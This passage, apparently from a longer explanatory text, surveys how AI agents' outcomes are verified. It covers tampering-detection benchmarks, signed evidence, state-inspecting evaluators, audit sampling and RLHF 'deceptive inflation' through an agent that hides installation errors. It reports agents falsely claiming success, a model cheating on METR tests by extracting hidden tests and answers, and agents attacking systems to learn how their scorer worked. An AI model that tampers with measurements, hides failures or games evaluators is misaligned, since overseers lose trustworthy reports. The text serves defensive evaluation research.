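These checks depend on a limit to how many sensors one cause can alter. Suppose each of the five thermometers has an independent 10% chance of being corrupted. The chance that at least three are corrupted is 0.9%. If all five also send their readings through one computer, which has a 5% chance of being corrupted, the chance of a corrupted majority rises to 5.8%, and adding more thermometers cannot bring it below 5%.

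Even these figures are too optimistic if the agent tampers with the sensors. Random faults would rarely affect more than two thermometers, but an agent has no reason to stop at two. The q in the condition should therefore be the number of sensors the agent could alter, whether through one action or several. If the agent can edit the file that stores all five readings, q is 5 and the evaluator has no protection. The same is true if the agent can place a heater beside all five thermometers, even though every thermometer would be working perfectly.

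When choosing an additional measurement, it makes sense to ask what it shares with the existing ones. Two queries to the same database share almost everything, while a database record and a statement from the customer's bank share much less. An agent with access to the airline's systems can't edit the bank statement.

### A benchmark for tampering detectors

If an agent can tamper with every measurement, the measurements may all agree and still be wrong. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a detector can recognise such cases. They describe their experiments as the first to use the structure of multiple measurements for this purpose. Each case consists of a text, several yes-or-no measurements of whether an outcome occurred, and the correct answer. When every measurement is yes, the case is a real positive if the outcome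 occurred and a fake positive if it did not.

The detector's designer starts with a trusted set of simple cases, in which the measurements always match the truth, and a larger untrusted set that has measurements but no true labels. Roger and colleagues have in mind an AI system that first learns by imitating people, while its overseers can still understand what it does, and then learns from rewards, after which they may no longer understand it.

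The last column of the table gives the share of unanimous positives that are fake, calculated from the published make-up of the training data. These shares result from the design of the datasets and don't measure how common tampering is in practice.

| Dataset | What the detector has to find out | Measurements | Fake share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Whether a short program leaves a "diamond" in a list | Checks of shine, hardness and text description | 20% |
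| Generated stories | Whether an AI in a story will meet its profit target | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | 45% |
| Text properties | Whether a text meets the last of several conditions | Signs of three edits that should follow if it does | 9% |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is right | Results of 5 to 10 tests | 11% |

GPT-4 wrote the stories and also supplied both the auditor's findings and the "truth" about the profits.

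Each method builds on a small language model that predicts the measurements from the text. To predict whether the three checks will find a diamond, the model may need to compute whether the diamond is still there. A probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity, might be able to extract that information. The models predicted whether all measurements would be positive with an AUROC of 0.93 for the diamonds, 0.91 for the stories, 0.75 for the text properties and 0.80 for the functions. Because the last two scores are lower, it is less certain that the models computed the truth in those cases.

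The most successful method overall looks for evidence of failed tampering. If someone interferes with one of two cameras, the recordings will conflict. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to distinguish cases with conflicting measurements from trusted cases, then applied it to cases where every measurement was positive. They hoped that successful tampering would resemble failed tampering inside the model.

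Another probe learns to distinguish trusted positives from untrusted ones, on the assumption that fake positives look stranger than real ones. A third method first removes the information about whether all measurements are positive, so the probe must rely on other information. The fourth, exclusion fine-tuning, trains without part of the untrusted data to discourage the model from linking signs of tampering with a positive result. The baselines were models trained in the ordinary way on the trusted cases alone or on the measurements from all cases.

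On the diamonds, all four methods beat the baselines, but the paper contradicts itself about whether they came close to a probe trained on the true labels. Its summary table says they did, while its results section says none did. *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, the team's online summary, also says that no method comes close to what training on true labels achieves.

On the stories, the probe for failed tampering was far from perfect but did better than every other method except a probe trained on true labels, which made almost no errors. A probe trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so it tended to rate fake positives as more genuine than real ones. On the text properties, the probe for failed tampering also beat the baselines but did much worse than the probe trained on true labels. No method beat the baselines on the functions.

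The function dataset may be a poor test of tampering detection. One of its fake positives is a program that should add two numbers but doubles the first one. It passes because the two tests happen to be 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. There are too few tests, but nothing has altered them, so this isn't tampering in Everitt and colleagues' sense. A program that fails one test also leaves none of the signs of attempted interference that the most successful method needs.

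Roger and colleagues used fixed datasets, without an agent trying to avoid detection. An agent that learned to tamper only when it was sure to succeed would leave few conflicting measurements to learn from. They also did not choose a score at which to reject a case, which anyone using such a detector would have to do.

### Which tasks allow redundant measurements

The team claimed that, for many tasks, measuring concrete short-term outcomes would be enough to prevent most failures that aren't immediately catastrophic. The team's example is a power plant whose AI operator might buy and resell electricity instead of generating it, or hack the meters. A reviewer on the online summary's page accepts that the problem is important but argues that robust, redundant measurements can't be built for most of the important tasks people want AI systems to do.

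The two positions are closer than they sound, because the team also acknowledges that some work does not break down into outcomes of this kind. If people can recognise good research only once it has solved the problem, early measurements will not show whether an AI researcher is making progress, even if nobody tampers with them. A refund, by contrast, leaves traces in several places that different organisations control. Redundant measurements are therefore most useful for tasks with physical or financial results. They help much less with a legal opinion or a research plan, where extra measurements are likely to be more opinions about the same text.

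The reviewer was also disappointed that others had made so little use of the benchmark. At the time of the review, the paper had two citations, and the reviewer had seen no work on the forum that used the datasets directly. In another comment on the page, someone offers a trained model for the diamond dataset to anyone who wants to replicate the results.

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) also starts from a trusted set, and tests whether a model produced a new output through mechanisms absent from that set. It uses influence functions, which estimate how far two cases depend on the same model parameters. If a new case has little of this overlap with any trusted case, the method treats it as an anomaly.

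To use this against tampering, an evaluator would also have to tell harmful anomalies from harmless ones. An agent may complete a task honestly in a way that no trusted case covers. Roger and colleagues require a detector to accept such cases, but a measure of unfamiliarity alone would tend to reject them.

### What a signature proves

Some tampering happens after the measurement, when someone edits an image or a log before it reaches the evaluator. Digital signatures make such edits detectable. A camera with signed capture computes a short fingerprint of each image file and signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the camera's key signed exactly this file, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. Provenance standards such as C2PA add a signed record of a file's origin and later edits.

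A valid signature proves where a file came from, but not that what it shows is true. If someone holds a photograph in front of the lens, the camera will sign the resulting image like any other. The GPS receiver in the self-driving car example could likewise sign a false location. In terms of the measuring relation, a signature protects only the part of θ that comes after signing.

The signature also doesn't show that the file belongs to the current case. A customer could submit a genuine, signed photograph of last year's broken vase. To prevent this, the evaluator can send a fresh random number and require the camera to include it in the signed record, which proves that the camera signed the record after the request.

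Who controls the key matters as much as the signature. If an agent can have any file signed on request, the signature shows only that the agent submitted the file. A refund receipt is much better evidence if the payment company signs it with a key that the airline's agent can't use.

Logs can use a similar method. Each entry includes the fingerprint of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain. The operator has to keep a copy of the latest fingerprint where the agent can't reach it, or the agent could change an entry and rebuild the rest of the chain. This method can't reveal events that were never logged.

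The weight of a signed photograph as evidence depends on how often false claims come with one. As an invented example, suppose 90% of claims for damaged parcels are honest. Honest customers send a signed photograph 20% of the time, because few own a suitable camera, and dishonest ones do so 1% of the time, because they would have to stage the damage. A signed photograph then raises the probability that a claim is honest from 90% to 99.4%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 88%. If suitable cameras became so common that honest customers sent a signed photograph 95% of the time, a claim without one would have only a 31% chance of being honest.

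## Inspecting the resulting state directly

An evaluator with access to the computer an agent worked on can choose what to inspect, whereas even a signed photograph shows only what its sender chose to photograph. Once the agent has finished, the evaluator can open the file, query the database or read the settings.

*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this kind of inspection, designed for agents that operate phones and computers through the screen, as a person would. The evaluator is a language model that can take fresh screenshots and run code to read files and databases.

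### From instruction to verdict

On a live machine, VeriCUA works as follows.

1. Inspect the context. An instruction to save a note doesn't say where the app keeps its notes, so the evaluator first looks at the installed apps, their folders and the layout of their databases.
2. Write checkable requirements. Each one is a single statement about the final state, marked "hard" if the task fails without it and "soft" otherwise.
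3. Choose checks. The evaluator picks a reading that could settle an open requirement, looks at the result, and uses it to pick the next one.
4. Mark each requirement met, unmet or unknown. One suitable reading of stored data is enough for "met". "Unmet" takes two refutations from separate checks, which guards against a check that looked in the wrong place.
5. Combine the marks by a fixed rule. The run is a success if every hard requirement is met and a failure if any is unmet. Otherwise the evaluator abstains.

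In the second step, Sun and colleagues tell the model to treat quantities as exact, so "take one video" requires exactly one new video. In one test run, the user asked for one clip, but the agent recorded three and reported success. Two simpler evaluators accepted the run, while VeriCUA found the extra clips in the phone's media store.

Requirements can also be too strict. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that language models often add conditions the task never stated, and that a model which writes and applies its criteria in one step tends to fit them to what the agent did. Their evaluator therefore writes its criteria from the task alone. Sun and colleagues accept some of this risk by letting the model look around before it writes its criteria, because otherwise it may search for evidence in places that don't exist. To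 limit the risk, every hard requirement must follow from the instruction. The model can look for evidence in a folder it discovers, but it can't add a hard requirement just because it found the folder.

### An edit that was never saved

VeriCUA labels each piece of evidence as asserted (the agent's intentions and claims) or attested (observations of the resulting state). Asserted evidence can suggest what to check, but it can't by itself establish that a requirement is met. The software that carries out each reading attaches the label, so the model can't label a claim as an observation. The software also rejects any finding that cites a reading the model never made.

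Suppose a user asks an agent to change the date of a meeting in a note from 12 May to 14 May. The agent types the new date, reports that it has updated the note, and stops without saving. The requirement is that the saved note gives the date as 14 May. The evaluator might collect this evidence:

| Evidence | Type | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message that it updated the note | Asserted | Nothing yet, but it suggests which note to open |
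| A log entry showing that the agent typed "14 May" | Asserted | The agent attempted the edit |
| A screenshot taken afterwards, showing "14 May" | Attested, temporary | The new date was on the screen |
| The contents of the file, which still give "12 May" | Attested, stored | The file has the old date |
| The file's modification time, which is before the run began | Attested, stored | Nothing has changed the file since |

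The first three items are consistent with a successful edit, and a judge that received only the screenshot would probably accept the run. Each of the last two is enough to refute that the edit succeeded, so VeriCUA would mark the requirement unmet and the run a failure. If the evaluator had no access to the file, the requirement would stay unknown, because a screenshot of the text doesn't show whether anyone saved it.

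The rule discards some information, since a claim of success from an agent that rarely makes false claims is good evidence. But it works even if the evaluator doesn't know how often the agent makes false claims.

"Attested" describes where evidence came from and doesn't guarantee it's true. If the agent has tampered with the file or its modification time, the reading will be attested but false.

### Results against simpler evaluators

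Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with two other evaluators, all using Gemini 3 Flash. One judged each run from the instruction and the final screenshot. For the other, the model wrote a script for each task and ran it once on the machine, without inspecting the context first. The tests covered phone apps (AndroidWorld), desktop programs (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). The table gives the false positive rate, the share of failed runs that an evaluator accepts as successes.

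| Benchmark | Screenshot judge | Generated script | VeriCUA | Runs VeriCUA decided | Accuracy on decided runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld | 15.4% | 16.9% | 7.7% | 82% | 95.1% |
| OSWorld | 27.9% | 25.9% | 13.9% | 78% | 88.7% |
| ScienceBoard | 24.8% | 21.7% | 5.4% | 70% | 91.6% |

An evaluator that abstained on every run would have a false positive rate of zero, so false positive rates should be read alongside the share of successful runs that each evaluator accepted. If abstentions count as rejections, VeriCUA accepted more of the successful runs than the screenshot judge on AndroidWorld (88% against 70%), the same share on ScienceBoard (60%) and slightly fewer on OSWorld (71% against 75%). Caution therefore doesn't explain most of the reduction in false positives. The ScienceBoard rates imply that both evaluators accepted 24 of the 40 successful runs, but the judge also accepted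 32 failed runs and VeriCUA accepted 7.

The AndroidWorld result is less secure because the counts are small. Out of about 40 failures, VeriCUA wrongly accepted 3 and the judge 6. The OSWorld figures imply 28 and 56 out of about 200. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 to mistakes in the benchmark's grader, which had marked successful runs as failures. The judge's 56 may include many of the same runs, so correcting only VeriCUA's rate would bias the comparison in its favor.

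Using a stronger model left the gap almost unchanged. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the screenshot judge's accuracy on AndroidWorld rose from 78.4% to 79.7%, and VeriCUA's rose from 90.5% to 91.9%.

Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on AndroidWorld with access to the screen but not to stored data. It wrongly accepted 3 failed runs, the same number as with full access, but it decided only 45% of cases instead of 82%. Under these evidence rules, access to files and databases mainly let the evaluator decide cases on which it would otherwise have abstained.

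Screenshots can be enough when the outcome appears on the screen. On web tasks, Rosset and colleagues' evaluator used only recorded material and wrongly accepted 1% of failed runs in one set and 8% in another. It scores every screenshot for relevance to each requirement, then examines the most relevant ones for each requirement. Two earlier screenshot judges wrongly accepted 7 to 28% of the same failed runs, even with the same underlying model. However, Rosset and colleagues' evaluator also rejected nearly a third of the runs that people had marked as successes.

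An evaluator that has only a recording can search it more carefully but can't make new observations. On 1,019 recorded runs with human labels, VeriCUA agreed with the labels 87.2% of the time, while a judge that made a single call to the same model agreed 87.0% of the time. VeriCUA did much better on the 284 hardest runs (70.4% against 57.0%), so it must have done worse on the others. When the recording doesn't settle a case, this version of VeriCUA uses its initial overall judgment instead of abstaining.

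Inspection is also slower and uses more tokens (the units of text a model processes). On AndroidWorld, VeriCUA used about 39,000 tokens and took 97 seconds per run, compared with 16,000 tokens and 60 seconds for the generated script. Sun and colleagues consider VeriCUA better suited to selecting training data and assigning rewards than to interactive use.

### Choosing checks and knowing when to stop

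Access to the environment helps only if the evaluator uses it well. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models do this on 155 tasks with 516 recorded runs. The tasks involve web research, files and databases, and office documents. For all but the web research tasks, the benchmark replayed each run so that the judge could inspect the environment as the agent had left it.

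Access to tools raised GPT-5-mini's F1 score from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 0.64 to 0.77. These scores leave a lot of room for improvement, since a judge that accepts every run scores 0.67 on a test set where half the runs are successes.

The gain varied widely by task. For GPT-5-mini, it was 0.31 on presentations but only 0.02 on one type of database. Gemini 3 Pro, a stronger model, scored 0.75 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini with them, so inspection doesn't always make up for a weaker model. Giving DeepSeek more rounds of interaction improved its scores, but asking for more reasoning didn't reliably help either model.

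*VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a separate paper about a different system with the same name, describes training a model to decide what to check and when to stop. In one example, the task requires speaker notes on every slide of a presentation, so a single slide without notes proves failure. GPT-5.4, working from a prompt, asked for a comparison of every slide and never reached a verdict. The trained model looked for a slide without notes, found one and stopped.

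The system has two parts. A judge writes the checks and gives the verdict, and a second model, which doesn't change during training, runs the checks on the machine. The judge learns from comparing its verdicts with the correct outcomes. Its reward is highest when it gives a correct verdict without inspection, and its penalty for a wrong verdict is larger if it skipped inspection.

The trained 4-billion-parameter judge agreed with the correct outcome 74.08% of the time on average across three benchmarks. GPT-5.4, with worked examples in its prompt, agreed 68.72% of the time and used roughly twice as many tokens for its inspections. Wang and colleagues conclude that the strategy matters more than the size of the model. The result is weaker on web tasks, where the judge, which had trained only on desktop tasks, agreed 62.75% of the time, compared with 61.50% before training.

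The two systems with the same name treat uncertainty in opposite ways. Sun and colleagues' evaluator abstains if it can't settle a live case, whereas Wang and colleagues give their judge its lowest reward for ending without a verdict, which pushes it to guess when the evidence is insufficient. Someone who wants to know which verdicts to trust would do better with Sun and colleagues' approach.

### Errors in the check itself

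A database read or a file check is still an observation, and it can be wrong even without tampering. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built programs that check the state of 33 desktop applications. The final version of these programs agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 completed tasks, while an LLM judge that read the agent's actions and selected screenshots agreed with them on 95. Some of the errors that misled the judge were tiny on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two adjacent ones.

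The first version was less reliable, even though it had passed its own tests. Wei and colleagues ran it on 450 simple tasks, investigated every disagreement with an LLM judge, and traced 76 of them to errors in the checking programs. After they repaired 68 of these, agreement with the human reviewers rose from 85.2% to 94.1%. This procedure can't find an error that the LLM judge shares, because the two verdicts then agree.

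Checking can also change the state. Before running its checks, Wei and colleagues' software tries to save the work in applications where saving matters. In the meeting note example, this could write the new date to the file, and the check would find "14 May" there. The reading would be accurate, but the agent hadn't left the file in that state. This might be acceptable when testing whether an agent can edit documents, but it would hide the agent's failure to save from someone who wants to know whether the user's note is up to date.

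Wang and colleagues note that inspecting a program through its interface can disturb unsaved edits and open dialog boxes, and that rerunning the agent may not produce the same state. They tell the model to inspect and do nothing else, but nothing in the design prevents an accidental click. Sun and colleagues restrict VeriCUA to a fixed list of read-only commands. On AndroidWorld they also save a snapshot of the phone so they can repeat the inspection on an identical state.

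A check can also read the state correctly and draw the wrong conclusion. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) examined ten widely used agent benchmarks and found that seven had flawed checks for whether a task had succeeded. One benchmark could give a perfect score to an agent that completed no tasks.

Their simplest example involves tau-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Advani used. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. A good agent looks up the rules and refuses, which leaves the database as it was. An agent that returns nothing also leaves the database as it was, and such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, outscoring one based on GPT-4o. The evaluator also needs the conversation to tell a competent refusal from no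 work at all.

Zhu and colleagues recommend that a state check accept every final state a successful agent could reach, and that it also examine parts of the state that the task shouldn't affect. The second recommendation matters because a list of requirements rarely mentions the harm an agent might do along the way, such as adding an unrequested warranty when it buys the right product. Rosset and colleagues go through each run a second time just to look for such side effects. An evaluator with access to the machine could compare the whole state before and after the run, but would then have to separate harmful changes from the many that software makes by itself.

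### The right result by the wrong route

Even a complete and accurate reading of the final state may not answer the question, because it can fail to show that a step was skipped, such as the eligibility check in Mohammadi's support desk.

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for such cases among the runs that tau-bench had counted as successes. They gave GPT-5 the company's policy, the correct solution and the full record of each run, and had it check six things:

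- whether the agent's actions followed the policy
- whether it described the policy correctly
- whether it did what it said it had done
- whether it reported data correctly
- whether it respected the user's wishes
- whether it answered the user's questions.

A run counted as a "corrupt success" if it failed any of these.

By this standard, about 27% of GPT-5's reported successes involved a violation, compared with 76 to 78% of Mistral-Large-3's. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell in between. Counting only successes without a violation, Mistral's success rate on the retail tasks fell from 68% to 16% and Kimi's from 61% to 27%, which put Kimi ahead.

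On the airline tasks, actions against policy made up only 24 to 35% of the violations, depending on the model. Many of the others were misstatements, such as a wrong account of the cancellation rules or an incorrect refund calculation. These figures therefore don't mean that agents took forbidden actions in up to 78% of their successes. A customer might still act on a misstatement, but a company would probably treat it differently from an unauthorised payment.

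GPT-5 judged its own runs as well as those of the other two models. Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline runs that GPT-5 had flagged as corrupt and confirmed about 94 to 95% of them for each model, so false alarms are unlikely to explain the result. Because they read only flagged runs, this check doesn't measure how many violations GPT-5 missed.

How evaluators count a successful run that broke the rules can matter more than any detail of the measurement. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests METR would grade it with,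 and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| How METR counted runs with detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three calculations used the same model output but treated cheating differently. METR doesn't regard any of the estimates as a robust measurement of the model's abilities. If METR counts cheating as failure, it may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly, and any cheating it doesn't detect still counts as success. If it excludes the runs in which the model cheated, it has no data for several of the most informative long tasks. If it counts cheating as success, the result partly measures how easy the tests are to exploit.

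A reader therefore has to decide what such a figure should measure before using it. The lowest estimate comes closest to measuring how long a task the model will complete within the rules. None of the three estimates shows what the model could do if it didn't cheat.

### Auditing a sample of claims

Inspecting every outcome may be too expensive, especially if a person has to do it. An operator can instead inspect a random sample of the agent's claims. If a share p of all claims is false, the chance that n randomly chosen claims include at least one false one is

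1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 5% of claims are false, 59 audits give a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A 95% chance requires 299 audits if 1% of claims are false, and 2,995 if 0.1% are.

If all 59 audited claims are true, the operator can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 5% of claims are false. Out of 10,000 claims, nearly 500 could still be false. To estimate a false-claim rate of about 5% to within 2 percentage points, the operator would need to audit about 456 claims.

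This arithmetic assumes that auditing a false claim always detects it. If audits detect only a share d of false claims, p in the formula becomes p × d. When 5% of claims are false and audits detect 80% of those, it takes 74 audits instead of 59. A larger sample does not help find a type of false claim that the audits always miss.

The operator should choose which claims to audit at random, and only after the agent has made them, so that the agent can't take more care over the ones it expects someone to check. Auditing only the cases on which an automatic evaluator abstained would miss the errors it made with confidence. When VeriCUA did not abstain on OSWorld cases, its verdict was wrong about 11% of the time, according to the benchmark.

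An operator may still want to concentrate on suspicious claims, which works as long as the estimate corrects for the uneven sampling. Suppose a simple text classifier flags 1,000 of 10,000 claims. The operator audits 100 flagged claims and finds 30 false, then audits 100 of the others and finds 1 false. The sample contains 31 false claims out of 200, or 15.5%, which greatly overstates the overall rate. Applying each group's rate to the whole group gives an estimate of 300 false claims among the 1,000 flagged and 90 among the other 9,000, or 3.9% overall. The figure of 90 is very uncertain because it is based on a single false claim, so the operator might want to use more of the audits on unflagged claims.

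Audits show how common false claims are, but they correct only the claims in the sample. A customer whose missing refund wasn't in the sample still doesn't have the money.

### Later effects and people's experience

Some outcomes don't exist yet when an evaluator looks for them. Sun and colleagues' inspection begins when the agent stops, and on AndroidWorld it examines a snapshot saved at the end of the run. The snapshot could show that an email is scheduled for tomorrow, but not whether it will arrive. Similarly, new code may pass every test today and fail next month when more people use it.

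An operator can repeat a check later if the effect will leave a record and someone knows when to look. But the agent may handle thousands of similar cases before the first result comes in. Waiting also makes it harder to tell what caused the result. If sales fall three months after an agent changes a shop's prices, the records will show the fall, but the new prices may not have caused it.

How people experienced the outcome is harder to inspect because no file or database records it. GPT-4.1 simulated the customers in Cao and colleagues' runs, so there was no real experience to measure. Rosset and colleagues asked human reviewers whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. To make the question answerable, they assumed, for example, that someone who asks for a restaurant table through one booking website would usually accept a booking through another. Real users may disagree, and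 the reviewers often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on outcomes was between 0.53 and 0.57 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect.

The operator can also ask the actual user, who may be the best source on whether the agent was clear, considerate or exhausting to deal with. But the user's answer is also a report, and it depends on what the user knows at the time. The airline customer who received a friendly message about a $686 refund might give the agent full marks that afternoon and a much lower rating after reading the next card statement.

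## Training a system on verdicts about appearances

Suppose the airline trains its agent on the ratings customers give on the afternoon of the conversation. A friendly false message about a refund earns full marks, so training makes such messages more common. The same ratings would do less damage if the airline used them only to measure the agent, because measuring it doesn't change how it behaves.

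An evaluator that is accurate enough for measuring an agent's success rate can still fail when used to train the agent. In a hypothetical example, an agent attempts 1,000 tasks. It succeeds at 700, visibly fails at 285, and fails at 15 in ways that look like success. An evaluator that accepts the successes and the 15 look-alikes has a false positive rate of 5% (15 of 300 failures). It puts the success rate at 71.5% when the true rate is 70%, which is close enough for most purposes. The developer then trains the agent to imitate the accepted runs. If the agent does this perfectly, about 979 of its next 1,000 tasks succeed and 21 fail while looking like successes. The agent is much better than before, but the evaluator's false positive rate is now 100% because it can't detect any of the remaining failures.

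Training makes the agent worse when a convincing failure is easier to produce than a success. Suppose honest attempts at harder tasks succeed 40% of the time, and the evaluator accepts all the successes and 5% of the failures, or 43% of attempts in all. If it also accepts 90% of faked results, training favours faking, and the measured success rate rises to 90% while the true rate falls to zero. Anyone who trains on an evaluator's verdicts therefore has to measure the evaluator's error rates again on the trained agent, preferably against a check not used in training.

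Agents may also look for an evaluator's weaknesses. METR reported in August 2026 that AI agents in a security evaluation had attacked another company's systems, apparently to learn how their scorer worked.

### Apparent return

Lang and colleagues analyse the problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method OpenAI used on the robot hand. The reward function learned from the raters' comparisons is called a reward model.

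Let s now stand for the whole sequence of states in a run, and let the true return, G(s), be the run's total value. As in the airline example, a rater who sees o scores the run by its expected value under the belief B(s | o). Call this score V(o). The rater prefers a run that looks like o to one that looks like o′ with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(o) − V(o′)])),

where a larger β means that the rater picks the better-looking run more consistently. With enough comparisons, the reward model can work out how much V differs between any two observations. Standard RLHF assumes that raters see everything, so it treats V as the value of the run itself. The agent therefore trains on the apparent return,

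G_obs(s) = Σ P(o | s) · V(o), summed over the observations o.

A rater can overestimate or underestimate a run's return. The overestimation error E⁺(s) is G_obs(s) − G(s) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The underestimation error E⁻(s) is G(s) − G_obs(s) when that is positive and 0 otherwise. The airline's false message had an apparent return of 0.90 and a true return of −1, so its overestimation error is 1.90. When the same message follows a real refund, the true return is +1, so the underestimation error is 0.10.

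### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing an agent with a reference agent. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation error and average apparent return are both higher than the reference agent's. It shows overjustification if its average underestimation error and average true return are both lower. They illustrate overjustification with a PhD student who meets an advisor for one hour a week and spends the whole hour going over past work in detail, which leaves no time to discuss what to do next. The advisor is better informed, but the student has used the hour badly.

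Their theorem compares two agents. The first is optimal for the true return but not the apparent return, and the second is optimal for the apparent return but not the true return. If each state always produces the same observation, the second agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

The proof takes only a few lines. For any agent,

average apparent return = average true return + average E⁺ − average E⁻.

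The agent that is optimal for appearances has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal agent, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger on average. This means that its average E⁺ is larger, its average E⁻ is smaller, or both. A larger E⁺ with a higher apparent return is called deceptive inflation, and a smaller E⁻ with a lower true return is called overjustification.

The theorem doesn't apply if one agent is best by both measures, so a rater's mistakes do no harm as long as they leave the best policy looking best. It also doesn't quantify how much worse the trained agent will be. It assumes unlimited comparisons from raters who calculate expected values, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues consider these assumptions optimistic and expect real raters to cause problems at least as bad.

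### The software installation

In their main example, the agent has installed graphics drivers and can now stop, try to install CUDA with normal logging, or try to install it with error messages suppressed. CUDA is software that lets programs run calculations on a graphics card. The rater sees only the log, which shows a successful installation with either kind of logging. If the installation fails with errors suppressed, the log is the same as if the agent had stopped.

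A run is worth 1 if the agent stops after installing the drivers, 11 if CUDA installs, −4 if the CUDA installation fails and the log shows it, and −5 if it fails and the agent hides it. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater assigns probability h to the possibility that the agent hid a failure, and values the run at (1 − h) × 1 + h × (−5), or 1 − 6h. The table gives the average return of each policy in two situations.

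| | Stop | Install and log errors | Install and hide errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of success, h = 0.5: true return | 1 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 50% chance of success, h = 0.5: apparent return | −2 | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 10% chance of success, h = 0.9: true return | 1 | −2.5 | −3.4 |
| 10% chance of success, h = 0.9: apparent return | −4.4 | −2.5 | −2.9 |

When the installation has a 50% chance of success, the best policy is to try it and log any errors, but training selects the policy that hides them. Hiding the errors is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimation error of 1.5.

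When the chance of success is only 10%, the agent should stop. But a suspicious rater takes the resulting silence for a hidden failure, so training favors overjustification, in which the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail and leaves the errors visible to show that it isn't hiding any.

Training favours hiding over logging when the rater values silence above a logged failure. This happens when 1 − 6h is greater than −4, where h is the rater's estimate of the probability that silence means a hidden failure. The rater therefore has to be more than 83% sure of a hidden failure before training stops favouring concealment. If the rater valued a hidden failure at −19, 25% would be enough. But that harsher value would also lower the score of an agent that rightly stops, since it leaves the same log as an agent that hides a failure. Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated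 rater's choices, and the resulting policy switched between hiding and logging exactly where this calculation predicts.

The rater's belief is also out of date once the agent has learned to hide errors. Silence from that agent always means a hidden failure, so h should be 1. The apparent return of hiding would then fall to its true value of 3, and logging would score higher. Lang and colleagues show more generally that an ideal reasoner who knew the agent's policy would give each policy the right average score. They call this case unrealistic, and the policy keeps changing during training, so the rater would have to keep relearning what silence means.

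A variant of the example shows that a log with no errors can also look too good. The agent has installed Python and can now install NumPy, a mathematics library. A successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one −1, each with a 50% chance. By default the log records only errors, so a success looks the same as not trying. The agent can ask for a verbose log that proves the success, but the rater dislikes reading it, which lowers the value of a success to 4. The best policy is to install with the default log, which has an average value of 2.

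If the rater is 90% sure that silence means a successful installation, an agent that does nothing appears to earn 4.5, and training selects it. If the rater gives silence only a 10% chance of meaning success, training selects the verbose log, which has a true return of 1.5. The rater in effect credits the agent that does nothing with work it never did, yet by Lang and colleagues' definitions that agent shows overjustification as well as deceptive inflation. "Overjustification" therefore refers to a change in two averages, and an agent can meet the definition without justifying anything.

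### What a correct model of the rater can recover

Part of the trouble comes from treating raters as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues also ask what a learner could recover if it knew exactly what each rater sees and believes. The comparisons would then tell it V(o) for every observation, up to a constant. But if two candidates for the true return give the same V for every observation, they predict the same choices, and no amount of data can separate them. This happens when their difference, D(s), satisfies

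Σ B(s | o) · D(s) = 0 for every observation o.

D must also be obtainable by assigning each state a reward and adding up the rewards over a run. Lang and colleagues call the set of all such differences the ambiguity. If the ambiguity contains only zero, the ratings determine the true return up to a constant.

Ambiguity remains in the CUDA example because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed errors. Suppose a rater who sees a success thinks both are equally likely. The true value of a success is 11 in either case, but values of 21 with suppression and 1 without it have the same average, so they fit the ratings equally well. A learner that settled on those values would assign 0.5 × 21 + 0.5 × (−5) = 8 to hiding errors and 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −1.5 to logging them. Its agent would hide errors even though the learner's model of the rater was perfect.

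The ambiguity disappears in the NumPy example, where the only runs that look alike are the quiet success and the run that stops after Python. The value of stopping follows from other runs, which the rater can identify, and the value of a quiet success then follows from the rater's score for silence.

Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated tests, two from each example. Standard RLHF never found the truly best policy. A learner that knew the rater's beliefs found it in three tests and hid errors in the fourth. They attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the ambiguity remained. They also constructed a case in which a return function that fits the ratings perfectly leads to a worse policy than ignoring the problem would.

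Where there is no ambiguity, small mistakes about the rater's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred return. But someone still has to find out what those beliefs are, and they may differ between raters. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer's state, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling what raters expect about the features that matter to them.

### Hiding information without a conflict of interest

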